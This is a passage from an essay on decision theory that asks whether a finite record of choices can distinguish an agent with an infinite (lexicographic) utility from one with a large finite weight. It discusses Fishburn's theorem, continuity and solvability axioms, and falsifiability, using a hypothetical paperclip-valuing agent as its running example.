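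Lee-Stronach's rule avoids this last result because it never excludes an act's most likely outcome. But which outcomes it excludes still depends on how we divide them. If we count the painkillers as one outcome and the deadly pills as ten, each deadly pill is negligible by comparison. If we also count each painkiller separately, all the pills are equally likely, and none is negligible.

Smith therefore replaces improbability with abnormality. On his account, an outcome is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. If a sober driver in a working car had a fatal accident on a short trip to the pharmacy, there would have to be such an explanation, such as a brake failure. The agent may therefore ignore this risk when a friend needs painkillers. Drawing a deadly pill at random needs no special explanation, even if only one pill in a billion is deadly. "A or B" is only as abnormal as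 the less abnormal of the two, so when an outcome is divided into parts, at least one part is no more abnormal than the whole. The agent therefore never ignores every outcome of an act, and Smith proves that the results stop changing once the division is fine enough.

This rule allows Kind Clippet to press her button if the only danger is that a burglar might happen to strike in those two seconds, but not if a random device has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the paperclip.

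This approach has problems too. Smith admits that an outcome can be both abnormal and probable, so the agent might be entitled to ignore something likely to happen, which he finds troubling. His rule also permits the agent to ignore abnormal risks but doesn't require it to. The agent complies whether it ignores the risk of a crash and drives to the pharmacy or counts that risk and stays at home. This may be reasonable as a claim about morality, but an observer can't use it to predict which the agent will do.

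Even an agent who ignores unlikely or abnormal outcomes can't always ignore small differences in probability. Suppose two acts each enter Kind Clippet in a raffle for a paperclip, one with a 90% chance of winning and the other with an 89.9999999999% chance. Losing is neither improbable nor abnormal in either raffle, so she can't ignore it, and the tiny difference between the chances still outweighs mankind's survival.

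### A threshold for catastrophe

Some public policy decisions have the same structure. Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, use lists to state the principle that society shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious threats. In their simplest model, the first entry is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and the second covers ordinary costs and benefits. Policymakers must therefore choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches defend this approach partly on the practical ground that a simple rule may still justify precautions when the probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for a standard calculation.

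Stefánsson objects in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that this gives tiny changes in probability enormous importance. Before CERN first ran its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but Stefánsson doubts that anyone could have been justified in putting the chance at exactly zero. If the chance was above zero, the rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits.

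CERN could have ignored the risk if the rule had included a threshold. But Stefánsson imagines a second critic raising the estimated chance from just below the threshold to just above it. That slight change would again make any benefit irrelevant. He makes the same objection to Lee-Stronach's and Martin Smith's rules, since both have a precise cut-off.

A vague threshold would avoid the sudden jump, but it can make an agent's preferences circular. Suppose God offers a government some economic growth in return for a negligible chance of human extinction. The government accepts, and God then offers a little more growth for a little more risk. If a tiny increase can never turn a negligible risk into a serious one, the government should accept every further offer. If each offer adds one chance in a billion, the risk reaches 10% after 100 million offers. That risk is not negligible, so the government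 should prefer the position it started from, even though it preferred each new offer to the one before. It could avoid this circle by treating neither option as permissible when it is unclear whether a risk is negligible, but then it sometimes couldn't choose.

The threshold for a catastrophe can cause the same problem. If a policymaker counts x patients in intensive care as a catastrophe but x − 1 as an ordinary harm, then economic benefits could outweigh the harm at x − 1 patients but never at x.

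Some of this difficulty also arises with finite values. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any theory of risky prospects has one of three unwelcome implications. It implies that we should risk arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize, that we should give up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or that "better than" is not transitive.

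### Lesser goods as means

Another reply keeps zero risk tolerance but denies that it leads to absurd behaviour. In *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, an essay published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding (2022) considers people who think that preventing extreme suffering always comes before preventing mild suffering. Huemer's argument suggests that they should ignore mild suffering and put everything into a narrow range of projects.

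Vinding answers that preventing extreme suffering takes many kinds of work, including basic research and improving cooperation. As people put more money into the best projects, other projects become the best use of the next pound. Ignoring mild suffering might also make people more likely to ignore extreme suffering. Nobody can be sure from the outside who is suffering extremely, since a person with severe depression may look well, and the uncertainty about animals is even greater.

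In his example, somebody can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger animals, each with a 51% chance. On average, 100 million animals in the first group are capable of extreme suffering, compared with 510,000 in the second. Other things being similar, a person who puts preventing extreme suffering first should therefore help the small animals, even though each one is probably incapable of it.

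This makes the priority easier to live with, but in all these cases people help with mild suffering because doing so might reduce extreme suffering, so the first entry in the list still determines what they do. If Kind Clippet protects mankind because people make paperclips, her behaviour looks kind but isn't evidence that she cares about mankind for its own sake. Vinding's separate argument gives lesser values a role of their own. If people were wholly uncertain how an act would affect extreme suffering, he writes, these views would still imply that they should reduce the mild suffering.

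### When the chances are equal

An experimenter can create a tie. Suppose she fills an urn with 90 white balls and 10 black ones and promises the agent a paperclip if she draws a white ball. Before the draw, the agent presses one of two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. Both take the same time to press, and neither affects the draw. An agent that puts the paperclip first but prefers tea to coffee must choose tea, while a one-zero agent may choose either.

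The tie has to exist in the agent's own beliefs, however, and an agent that doesn't trust the researcher might suspect that one button is secretly connected to the urn. The researcher can check by swapping the drinks between the buttons. If the agent chooses tea both before and after the swap, suspicion of a particular button can't explain its choices.

Perhaps the agent chooses tea because it thinks tea will keep it alert and help it guard the paperclip. To test this, the researcher can add a one-in-a-million chance of a paperclip to the coffee. If an agent that puts the paperclip first now switches to coffee, it thought tea's help was worth less than that chance. The researcher can repeat the test with smaller and smaller chances, which limits how much help the agent could expect from tea but never rules out this explanation.

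Ties also occur when an agent calculates with limited precision. A computer that stores probabilities in the common 32-bit format can't distinguish 0.90 from 0.8999999999991, because near 0.9 the numbers it can store are about 0.00000006 apart. If Kind Clippet ran on such a machine, both options would have the same first entry, and she would press the button. An agent that uses a simplified model of the world can reach the same result, because the model may leave out the two-second delay. Greater precision wouldn't necessarily make the paperclip safer, because calculating an effect of one part in a trillion takes time that the agent could spend guarding it.

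An agent that rounds still gives each act a definite score and compares the scores, so rounding doesn't make its preferences circular. But rounding produces sudden jumps. If the agent rounds to three decimal places, it treats 0.8996 and 0.9004 as equal but 0.8994 and 0.8996 as different, although the second pair is closer together. An observer who knew how the agent rounds could predict when its lesser values would determine its choice.

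The agent may also have no evidence about the direction of an effect. Pressing the button takes Kind Clippet two seconds, but the people she saves might later make her a paperclip or steal the one she has. If she thinks pressing is equally likely to raise or lower her chance of having a paperclip by one part in a trillion, the two possibilities cancel and she helps mankind. But if she came to think the harmful effect had a probability of 50.1%, the expected loss would be about two parts in a thousand trillion, and she would stop helping.

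The balance is less delicate if her evidence supports a range of estimates instead of a single probability. She could then turn to her lesser values whenever the estimates disagree about which act gives the better chance of a paperclip. Slight new evidence would usually leave the estimates in disagreement, so mankind's survival could decide many of her choices. But this rule can also lead her in a circle:

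| | Chance of the paperclip, low-theft estimate | Chance of the paperclip, high-theft estimate | Chance that mankind survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Plan E | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Plan F | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The estimates disagree about Plans D and E, so she chooses D for mankind's sake. They also disagree about E and F, so she chooses E for the same reason. But both estimates favour F over D, so she chooses F over D. An observer who offered her the plans in pairs would see her concern for mankind in two of the three choices. The observer would also see that her preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity, so no single list of utilities could describe her. She could avoid the circle by having no preference whenever the estimates disagree, but then her concern for mankind would no longer decide those choices.

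## Can choices distinguish infinite utility from a very large finite utility?

One claim in the LessWrong thread was that an agent that values outcome X infinitely acts exactly like one that gives X some large finite weight W and also cares about other things. An agent with lesser values can use them to break ties, so it is harder to tell apart from Kind Clippet than a one-zero agent is.

Suppose an observer knows what probabilities the agent assigns to the outcomes, and the agent values the paperclip infinitely in the sense of Hausner's lists, so its lesser values count only when its options offer equal chances of a paperclip. Could the observer ever see choices that no finite W would explain?

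### How large the weight has to be

For an agent with a finite weight, the expected utility of an act is W × P(X) + L, where L is the act's expected lesser value. With mankind's survival worth 1, the three acts are worth:

- Act 1: 0.90W + 0.10
- Act 2: 0.90W + 0.80
- Act 3: 0.91W

Act 2 beats Act 1 whatever W is, because 0.90W appears in both. Act 3 beats Act 2 if 0.01W is more than 0.80, which means W is above 80. An agent with W = 81 therefore ranks all three acts as Kind Clippet does, with expected utilities of 73.71 for Act 3, 73.70 for Act 2 and 73.00 for Act 1.

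The same calculation works for any finite record of choices. Each time the agent chooses the act with the higher chance of X, W must exceed the ratio of the lesser value given up to the probability of X gained. When the chances of X are equal, the terms containing W cancel and the choice depends only on the lesser values, as it does for the infinite agent. Because the record is finite, one of these ratios is the largest, and any W above it reproduces every choice.

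The weight W may have to be enormous, but it can still be finite. Kind Clippet refused to spend two seconds pressing the button that would help mankind. It gave up 0.70 in lesser value to avoid lowering the chance of the paperclip by about 0.9 trillionths, so W must be above roughly 780 billion.

### Fishburn's condition

This formula requires the observer to know the agent's lesser values. A 1975 theorem by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn removes that requirement. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, restate the theorem for an observer who has seen a finite number of choices between pairs of lotteries, all with outcomes from the same finite set.

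For each choice, the observer subtracts the rejected lottery's probabilities from the chosen lottery's, one outcome at a time. If an agent gives up a certain cup of coffee for a 30% chance of a paperclip and otherwise nothing, the differences are +0.30 for the paperclip, −1 for coffee and +0.70 for nothing. Fishburn's theorem states that some finite utility function gives every chosen lottery a higher expected utility than the rejected one exactly when no weighted average of these lists of differences is zero for all outcomes at once. (The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.)

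Allais's questions about francs show what a failure looks like. The majority's two choices give these differences:

| | Nothing | 100 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 100 million over the gamble | −0.01 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| 10% chance of 500 million over 11% chance of 100 million | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Average with equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is zero everywhere, so no utility function fits both choices. Lim and Strzalecki point out that a computer program checking only these two choices against the independence axiom would find no violation. The axiom connects the two choices through other lotteries, which nobody offered. Fishburn's condition detects the conflict directly.

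One half of the proof assumes that a utility function fits the record. Each list of differences then has positive expected utility, because the chosen lottery has higher expected utility than the rejected one. Any weighted average of the lists also has positive expected utility, so it can't be all zeros.

For the other half, we can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each outcome. The weighted averages fill a solid shape whose corners are among those points. If the point of all zeros lies outside the shape, some point u of the shape is nearest to it. Let u · v be the sum of the products of matching coordinates of u and v. Then u · v > 0 for every point v of the shape, because otherwise the shape would contain a point nearer to zero than u. The coordinates of u are finite, and if we use them as the utilities of the outcomes, every chosen lottery has a higher expected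 utility than the one rejected for it.

Lim and Strzalecki show that the condition can be checked with a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. They also show that the number of outcomes limits the size of the smallest set of conflicting choices. For lotteries over Kind Clippet's four outcomes, any record that fits no finite utility function contains a set of four or fewer choices that conflict with each other.

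In the theorem, choosing a lottery means strictly preferring it to the alternative. If choosing a lottery only meant liking it at least as much as the alternative, an agent that was indifferent to everything would fit any record of choices.

### Applying the condition to an infinite agent

Fishburn's theorem concerns ordinary utility functions, but we can derive a result about lexicographic agents from it.

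1. Whenever a lexicographic agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the difference between them has positive lexicographic utility. In other words, the first entry of its list that isn't zero is positive.
2. Take any weighted average of such differences, leaving out those with zero weight, and find the earliest entry that isn't zero for all of them. None of them can be negative at that entry, because it would be the first entry that isn't zero in that difference's list. At least one is positive, so the average is positive there and zero at all earlier entries.
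3. Every weighted average therefore has positive lexicographic utility. A difference of zero for every outcome has a utility of zero at every entry, so none of the averages can be zero for every outcome.
4. By Fishburn's theorem, some finite utility function fits all the choices.

Therefore, for any finite record of a lexicographic agent's strict choices, some finite utility function would produce the same choices. This holds even if the observer doesn't know the agent's lesser values, how many entries its list has, or which outcome it values infinitely. The same argument covers hyperreal and surreal utilities if the lotteries have real probabilities, because a weighted average of positive numbers is positive in those systems too.

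Literal infinity is an exception, because an agent for which Acts 1 and 2 tie may switch between them. If the observer counts both choices as strict preferences, no utility function fits, because the two utility differences sum to zero and so cannot both be positive.

Averaging over many people doesn't reveal infinite values either. Lim and Strzalecki also consider experiments that report only what share of people chose each lottery. They prove that a population with finite utilities could produce the shares exactly when the shares are a weighted average of answer patterns that individuals with finite utilities could give. By the argument above, every lexicographic agent's answers form such a pattern. So even if everyone in an experiment valued something infinitely, people with finite utilities could have produced the same shares.

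### A different weight for each record

The finite weight W that fits an agent's choices depends on which choices have been recorded. Suppose an observer sees Kind Clippet choose Act 3 over Act 2 and settles on W = 81. The observer then offers her Act 2 or a weaker version of Act 3 that gives a 90.5% chance of the paperclip and, again, no chance that mankind survives. She takes the weaker version, which an agent with W = 81 would turn down, because choosing it requires W to be above 0.80/0.005 = 160. The observer can raise W to 161 and fit both choices, but if she also accepted a 90.1% chance, W would have to be above 800. Some finite W fits any finite record of the infinite agent's choices, but no single W fits every such record.

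The two theories therefore support different predictions after each test. Under the finite theory, an observer who knows the lesser values and has seen only the choice of Act 3 over Act 2 can infer that W is above 80. The agent will then give up as much as 80 units of lesser value for each unit of probability it gains, but the theory doesn't imply what it will do beyond that rate. Under the infinite theory, the agent will make the exchange no matter how much lesser value it must give up per unit of probability.

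A good fit to a finite utility function can also be less informative than it appears. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, the results fit some utility function with probability 1, whatever the subjects choose. This happens because each new lottery has new prizes, and a theorist can give them whatever utilities the choices require. The largest collection of choices between lotteries, choices13k, used questions of this kind. When Lim and Strzalecki took each person's more frequent answer to each question, they found no violations of expected utility among the 4,741 people who had answered at least two questions.

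When utility was required to rise with the amount of money, 414 of the 2,035 people who had faced questions that could reveal a violation did violate the theory. An upper limit on W would similarly allow choices to contradict the theory. If a theorist assumes that the paperclip is worth no more than a million cups of coffee, an agent that gives up a coffee for a one-in-two-million chance of a paperclip contradicts the theory. Without a limit, the theorist can always choose a larger W to fit the choice.

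### Choosing from a continuous range

The derivation requires a finite number of comparisons, but a single choice from a continuous range of options contains infinitely many, because the agent rejects every other option.

Suppose an agent puts a share x of its effort into getting a paperclip and the rest into its lesser values, which gives it 1 − x in lesser value. Let the chance of a paperclip be 2x − x², so that each further bit of effort helps less than the one before. An agent with weight W maximizes

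W(2x − x²) + 1 − x.

Setting the derivative, 2W(1 − x) − 1, equal to zero gives x = 1 − 1/(2W), as long as W is at least ½. The infinite agent chooses x = 1, because the chance of a paperclip keeps rising until x reaches 1. No finite W leads to exactly x = 1, so one exact observation of x would distinguish the two agents.

The earlier formula for W explains why. By choosing x = 1 over some smaller x, the infinite agent gives up 1 − x in lesser value and gains 1 − (2x − x²) = (1 − x)² in its chance of a paperclip. The ratio of the value given up to the chance gained is 1/(1 − x), which is 100 when x is 0.99 and a million when x is 0.999999. This ratio grows without limit as x approaches 1, so no finite W can exceed it for every x below 1.

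Suppose instead that the chance of a paperclip is 0.5 + 0.4x, so that every bit of effort helps equally. Going from effort x to full effort gives up 1 − x in lesser value and gains 0.4(1 − x) in probability, so the ratio is 2.5 for every x. Any agent with W above 2.5 puts in all its effort, exactly as the infinite agent does. Even a perfect measurement can't distinguish them, although the options are still continuous.

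| Weight of the paperclip | Effort if the chance is 2x − x² | Effort if the chance is 0.5 + 0.4x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999995 | 1 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 |

If the chance of a paperclip is 2x − x², the effect of additional effort falls to zero as x approaches 1, so an agent with a finite weight always has a better use for the last bit of its time. If the chance is 0.5 + 0.4x, the last bit of effort raises it as much as the first.

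In *Theory of lexicographic multi-criteria optimization*, Rentmeesters, Tsai and Lin also distinguish these cases, explaining how lexicographic optimization differs from optimization restricted to proper Pareto optima. An option is a Pareto optimum if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. A Pareto optimum is proper if the rates of exchange between the goals are also bounded. In the curved example, x = 1 is a Pareto optimum but not a proper one, because the lesser value gained per unit of probability lost grows without limit as the move away from x = 1 gets smaller.

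Telling an infinite weight from every finite one would require measuring effort with no error, which is impossible in practice. If the observer can measure effort only to within 0.001, an agent that appears to put in all its effort may have any W of 500 or more. Measuring to within a millionth raises this lower limit to 500,000, but larger finite weights remain possible. If the agent falls measurably short of full effort, the observer can rule out an infinite weight. A reading of 0.995 with an error of 0.001, for example, would put W between about 83 and 125.

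The separation also disappears if the agent can't divide its effort finely enough. Suppose it has a 40-hour week and must plan in whole minutes. If it spends the last of its 2,400 minutes on the paperclip, it gives up 1/2,400 in lesser value and gains (1/2,400)² in probability. Any agent with W above 2,400 therefore spends every minute on the paperclip, as the infinite agent does.

### Weights in optimization problems

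Engineers and planners often put goals in strict order, such as safety before cost, but a single number can be more convenient to maximize. They therefore have a practical reason to ask when a large finite weight can replace an absolute priority. Sherali studied how to calculate suitable weights in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982). Sherali and Soyster proved in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that such weights exist for every lexicographic linear program. In these programs, the goals are strictly ordered, and all goals and constraints are linear, as in the effort problem, where the chance of a paperclip was 0.5 + 0.4x.

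The argument about the largest ratio applies whenever the set of available plans is finite. *Lexicographic optima in the multicriteria discrete optimization problem* (Emelichev and Kravtsov, 1995) shows that a weighted sum of the goals can yield any lexicographic optimum on such a set. A linear program usually has infinitely many available plans, but they form a shape with flat sides, so from any plan that isn't optimal, at least one of a finite list of directions leads to a better plan. The rate of exchange between the goals is constant along each direction, so there is again a largest ratio. This argument doesn't cover the curved effort problem, which has no such list of directions.

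Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, calculate a weight that works. Suppose all the coefficients in the goals and constraints are whole numbers. The last goal gets weight 1, the one before it N, the one before that N², and so on. The weighted problem has exactly the same solutions as the lexicographic one if

N ≥ 3 × Δ × c.

Here c is the largest sum of any one goal's coefficients, ignoring minus signs. Δ is the largest determinant, again ignoring sign, of any square block of the table of constraint coefficients. When the variables must be whole numbers, the bound is multiplied by the number of variables.

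The bound can be much larger than necessary. To apply it to the linear effort problem, we multiply the paperclip goal by 10, which changes its coefficient from 0.4 to 4. The coefficient of the lesser goal is 1 and Δ is 1, so the bound requires N to be at least 12. This corresponds to W = 120 on the original scale, although any W above 2.5 is enough.

Earlier methods produced weights that depended on how much of each resource was available. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that their method gives weights that work for every amount, as long as the coefficients stay the same. An observer could therefore watch a lexicographic agent solve the same linear program with every possible budget, measure each of its infinitely many solutions exactly, and still find one finite weight that reproduces them all. To reveal an infinite value, even an infinite record must include choices that push the ratio above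 every limit.

The weights grow quickly when there are many levels of priority. In *On lexicographic approximations of integer programs*, Eldredge and Gupte (2016) describe a rule for goals measured in whole numbers. Each weight is 1 more than the most that all the less important goals could add to the total. For three goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so achieving the most important goal counts for more than achieving the other two. With 30 such goals, the largest weight is 2²⁹, or about 537 million. Eldredge and Gupte conclude that all the known weights of this kind are usable only when there are few goals.

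*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same technique in theoretical work. It combines a long series of goals by weighting them by descending powers of one large number, and proves that later goals can't reverse the ranking set by the first goal on which two solutions differ.

Planners also use the method for everyday problems. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) considers a company that wants first to complete as much work as possible, and only then to keep travel costs low. One version of the model multiplies the completed work by a large constant and combines the result with travel costs in a single score. The researchers calculate the constant from the problem and add 1 to make the priority strict.

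Finding a suitable weight can be so slow that some researchers prefer infinite numbers. In *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* (2018), Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev give each goal a weight infinitely smaller than the one before and adapt a standard algorithm to calculate with such numbers. Their infinitesimal weights lead to the same plans as sufficiently large finite ones, but the planner doesn't have to work out how large a finite weight must be.

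## Can either hypothesis be refuted by evidence?

No finite record of choices can prove that an agent values a paperclip infinitely, because some finite weight W would fit the same record. However, a single choice may be enough to prove that the agent does not value it infinitely.

Suppose an agent has some chance of getting a paperclip, and a cup of coffee is worth 1 unit of utility to it. An observer who knows the agent's probabilities offers it a coffee in exchange for part of that chance. If the agent values the paperclip infinitely, it will refuse every such trade. If it gives up a 1/2,000 chance for the coffee, the paperclip is worth at most 2,000 units to it, and the infinite hypothesis is false.

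The finite hypothesis is only that some finite W exists. If the agent refuses to give up a 1/2,000 chance, W must be at least 2,000, and if it refuses to give up one chance in a million, W must be at least a million. Refusing to give up a smaller chance raises the lowest W that fits, but some finite W always fits, so no finite series of refusals can refute the hypothesis.

A stated weight is easier to test. If W is 1,000, a 1/2,000 chance of the paperclip is worth only half a coffee, so the agent should give up that chance for a coffee. Refusing would refute every weight below 2,000, while accepting would refute the infinite hypothesis and every weight above 2,000. If the agent refuses to give up a 1/2,000 chance for a coffee but gives up a 1/8,000 chance, W lies between 2,000 and 8,000, and further offers can narrow the range.

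Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, recall an example from the philosopher Karl Popper with the same logic. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white and proves that a non-white swan exists, which no number of white swans can refute. The infinite hypothesis implies that the agent refuses all trades, and the finite hypothesis implies only that it would accept some trade. One accepted trade therefore refutes the infinite hypothesis and proves the finite one, which no number of refusals can refute.

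Dale (2022) shows in *The Model Theory of Falsification* that Newtonian mechanics is similar. If some smooth motion could produce a finite set of measured positions, velocities and accelerations, then some force law also fits them, so no such measurements can refute the claim that a force law exists. But the claim that no force acts on a particle is easy to test, because every later sighting must lie on the straight line through the first two.

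Some records, such as the majority's answers to Allais's questions, conflict with every finite W. But they also conflict with lexicographic utility, because both theories assume independence. Chambers and his co-authors handle such cases by fixing a base theory and asking what a further hypothesis adds to it. If the base theory is completeness, transitivity and independence, a finite record can refute the hypothesis that the weight is infinite, but not the hypothesis that it is finite.

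A single accepted trade refutes the infinite hypothesis only if the agent never makes mistakes. Experimental economists often assume that choices contain random errors, and Lim and Strzalecki warn that such errors can produce apparent violations of expected utility. An agent that values one outcome infinitely might also press the wrong button. If it errs in 2% of its choices, it would accept about one trade in 50, but the probability of its accepting ten in a row by mistake is only about one in 100 quadrillion.

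Refusals can't refute the finite hypothesis, but they can make it less likely. Suppose an observer gives a 10% probability each to an infinite weight and nine finite weights (10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to a billion). The agent then refuses to give up a one-in-five-million chance of the paperclip for a coffee. That rules out the six weights up to a million, so the infinite weight and the three remaining finite ones now have a probability of 25% each. If the observer's list of finite weights had no end, the probability of an infinite weight would approach 1 as the agent refused to give up ever smaller chances, without reaching it.

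### What a theory rules out

Chambers and his co-authors treat a theory as a class of possible worlds, which in decision theory means a class of possible preferences. A data set falsifies the theory if no member of the class is compatible with it. The data can be incomplete, as when an observer has seen an agent choose x over y and y over z but has never seen it choose between x and z.

*The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014) defines a theory's empirical content as the least restrictive theory observationally equivalent to it. To find it, we start with the preferences the theory allows and add every preference whose finite data sets are all compatible with the theory. Two theories have the same empirical content exactly when they rule out the same finite observations.

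Their example is a lexicographic ranking of pairs of real numbers. No utility function represents this ranking, but no finite data set drawn from it conflicts with utility maximization, so the ranking belongs to that theory's empirical content.

The theory that W is finite likewise excludes Kind Clippet but includes her in its empirical content, because any finite record of her choices fits some finite W. The reverse isn't true, since an agent with W = 1,000 would give up a 1/2,000 chance of a paperclip for a coffee and so doesn't belong to the empirical content of the infinite theory.

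Chambers and colleagues also prove that a theory equals its empirical content exactly when all its axioms can take the form "these observations never occur together". Transitivity has this form because it rules out an agent that likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, but doesn't like x at least as much as z. Absolute priority for the paperclip has it too, since the agent never takes a lower chance of a paperclip over a higher one. Continuity has a different form, because it requires some chance of a paperclip to be low enough for the agent to keep its coffee. An observer who has tried a thousand chances without finding one that low hasn't shown that none exists.

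### Is continuity only a technical axiom?

Many economists regard continuity as a mathematical convenience. Andrews (2026) writes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options, whereas Mongin allowed the axiom some empirical content. Mononen (2025) shows in *The Empirical Content of Expected Utility* that whether continuity adds empirical content depends on which version of independence accompanies it. Completeness, transitivity and strong independence together contain all the empirical content of expected utility theory, so continuity adds none to them. It does add content if strong independence is replaced with one of the weaker versions in common use.

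Lim and Strzalecki also state everything the theory implies about a finite record of choices, without mentioning continuity. Their strong independence axiom compares the differences in probability between the options in two choices. If the differences in the second choice are a positive multiple of those in the first, the agent must choose in the same direction both times. Allais's two questions have identical differences, so the majority's answers violate the axiom. For larger records, they extend the axiom to cases where the differences in one choice are a sum of positive multiples of the differences in others. They prove that a record satisfies the extended axiom exactly when some finite utility function fits it.

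We can see what continuity can add by starting with a weak, one-way version of independence. It says that if an agent likes A at least as much as B, it must like a mixture of A and C at least as much as the same mixture of B and C. This allows a strict preference between two options to become indifference when the agent mixes both with a third. An agent that values a paperclip at literal infinity can therefore prefer tea to coffee, yet be indifferent between a coin flip for a paperclip or tea and a coin flip for a paperclip or coffee.

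This agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and one-way independence, but no finite utility function fits both its preference for tea and its indifference between the coin flips. If an observer can detect the indifference, these two observations are enough to refute expected utility, even though they are consistent with the three axioms.

Continuity rules them out, and we can see why by reducing the paperclip's share of the gamble step by step:

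1. The agent likes the coin flip with coffee at least as much as the coin flip with tea.
2. Mix both gambles with a one-third chance of coffee. By one-way independence, the agent likes "⅓ paperclip, ⅔ coffee" at least as much as "⅓ paperclip, ⅓ coffee, ⅓ tea".
3. Mix both original gambles with a one-third chance of tea instead. The agent likes "⅓ paperclip, ⅓ coffee, ⅓ tea" at least as much as "⅓ paperclip, ⅔ tea".
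4. By transitivity, the agent likes the gamble with coffee at least as much as the gamble with tea when the paperclip's share is ⅓. Repeating the argument with suitable mixtures reduces the share to 1/5, then 1/9, then 1/17, and so on towards zero.
5. Under continuity, the same must hold when the share reaches zero, so the agent likes coffee at least as much as tea. This contradicts its preference for tea.

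*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) gives the general result that one-way independence and a mild form of continuity together imply strong independence. If we assume strong independence, it already rules out this agent, and continuity rules out no further observations.

Chambers and colleagues explain how an axiom can be untestable by itself but add content to another. Suppose an observer can see that an object has property R or property S, but can never see that it lacks either. The claim that everything has R is then untestable. Adding the claim that nothing with R has S implies that nothing has S, so observing one object with S would refute the two claims together, though it would refute neither alone.

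Mononen's *Expected Utility Without Linearity* replaces the independence axiom with the assumption that people cancel outcomes that two lotteries have in common. People who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice, satisfy this assumption without maximizing expected utility. Once Mononen adds continuity, only expected utility maximizers satisfy all the assumptions.

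Continuity rules out sudden jumps in how much a person values a gamble as its prizes change gradually. Suppose a person treats a 10% chance as if it counted for 0.15 and a 20% chance as if it counted for 0.25. A gamble with a 10% chance of £100 and a 10% chance of £99 is then worth about 0.30 times the value of £100. If the smaller prize rises gradually to £100, the gamble's worth stays near 0.30 until the prizes become equal, when it drops to 0.25 because they now form a single 20% chance. Mononen therefore proposes testing supposedly technical continuity assumptions through the behaviour they exclude.

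*Expected utility, independence, and continuity* finds that two familiar violations of independence are closely related if continuity holds, but less so without it. Allais's questions illustrate the first. In the second, people reverse their choice when an experimenter divides the chances of winning in both gambles by the same number.

The testable content belongs to the theory as a whole, and how much of it we attribute to continuity depends on which other axioms we choose. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) point out in *What are axiomatizations good for?* that if two descriptions of a theory are mathematically equivalent, the same data refute both. The economists who call continuity technical are right about agents that satisfy strong independence, including all lexicographic agents.

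### Separability and solvability

Utility functions over infinitely many options rely on another axiom that no finite record can test. This axiom, separability, requires a countable set of options such that, whenever the agent prefers y to x, some member of the set ranks between them or equal to one of them. If Kind Clippet can face every probability between 0 and 1, she violates separability for the same reason that no real-valued score can represent her preferences.

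Dale proves that adding separability to any first-order theory of preference doesn't change which finite observations the theory rules out. A first-order theory is one whose axioms refer to individual options but not to sets of them. Suppose a preference satisfies the theory and allows some finite observation. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, a standard result in logic, lets us restrict this preference to a countable set of options that includes the observed ones, with the theory still satisfied. This whole set then serves as the countable set that separability requires. Dale quotes the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls separability "a price we have to pay" for using a certain mathematical model.

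Dale's theorem doesn't settle the question about continuity, because it concerns rankings of options, not averages over probabilities. If Kind Clippet faced only lotteries with rational probabilities, there would be only countably many of them, so she would satisfy separability and a real-valued score could represent her ranking. That score couldn't be a finite expected utility, because she would still take any chance of a paperclip over coffee.

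Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker argued in 2003 that the empirical meaning of continuity is the solvability condition it implies. They thought theorists should state this condition explicitly, because it was unclear what else stronger continuity axioms imply for finite data. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) compares several versions of solvability. In the version closest to the continuity axiom for lotteries, an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must be indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C.

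Their example of a lexicographic preference that fails this condition also works for Kind Clippet:

| | Probability of the paperclip | Probability that mankind survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 1 |
| B | ⅓ | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

She prefers A to B and B to C. Any mixture of A and C makes mankind's survival certain and gives a chance between 0 and ½ of a paperclip. She prefers the mixture to B if that chance is ⅓ or more and prefers B if it is lower, so she is never indifferent between the two.

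An experimenter can look for the indifference point that solvability predicts, and Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues tested continuity in the laboratory in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*. But "empirical meaning" here is weaker than empirical content, because finding an indifference point confirms solvability in that case, while refuting it would require trying every mixture and finding none.

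### Recording indifference

Most experiments require the subject to choose, even if it has no preference. If a choice shows only that the subject weakly prefers the option it chose, any record of choices is consistent with indifference among all the options. In that case, the claim that some finite utility function exists rules out no choices, not even the majority's answers to the Allais problems.

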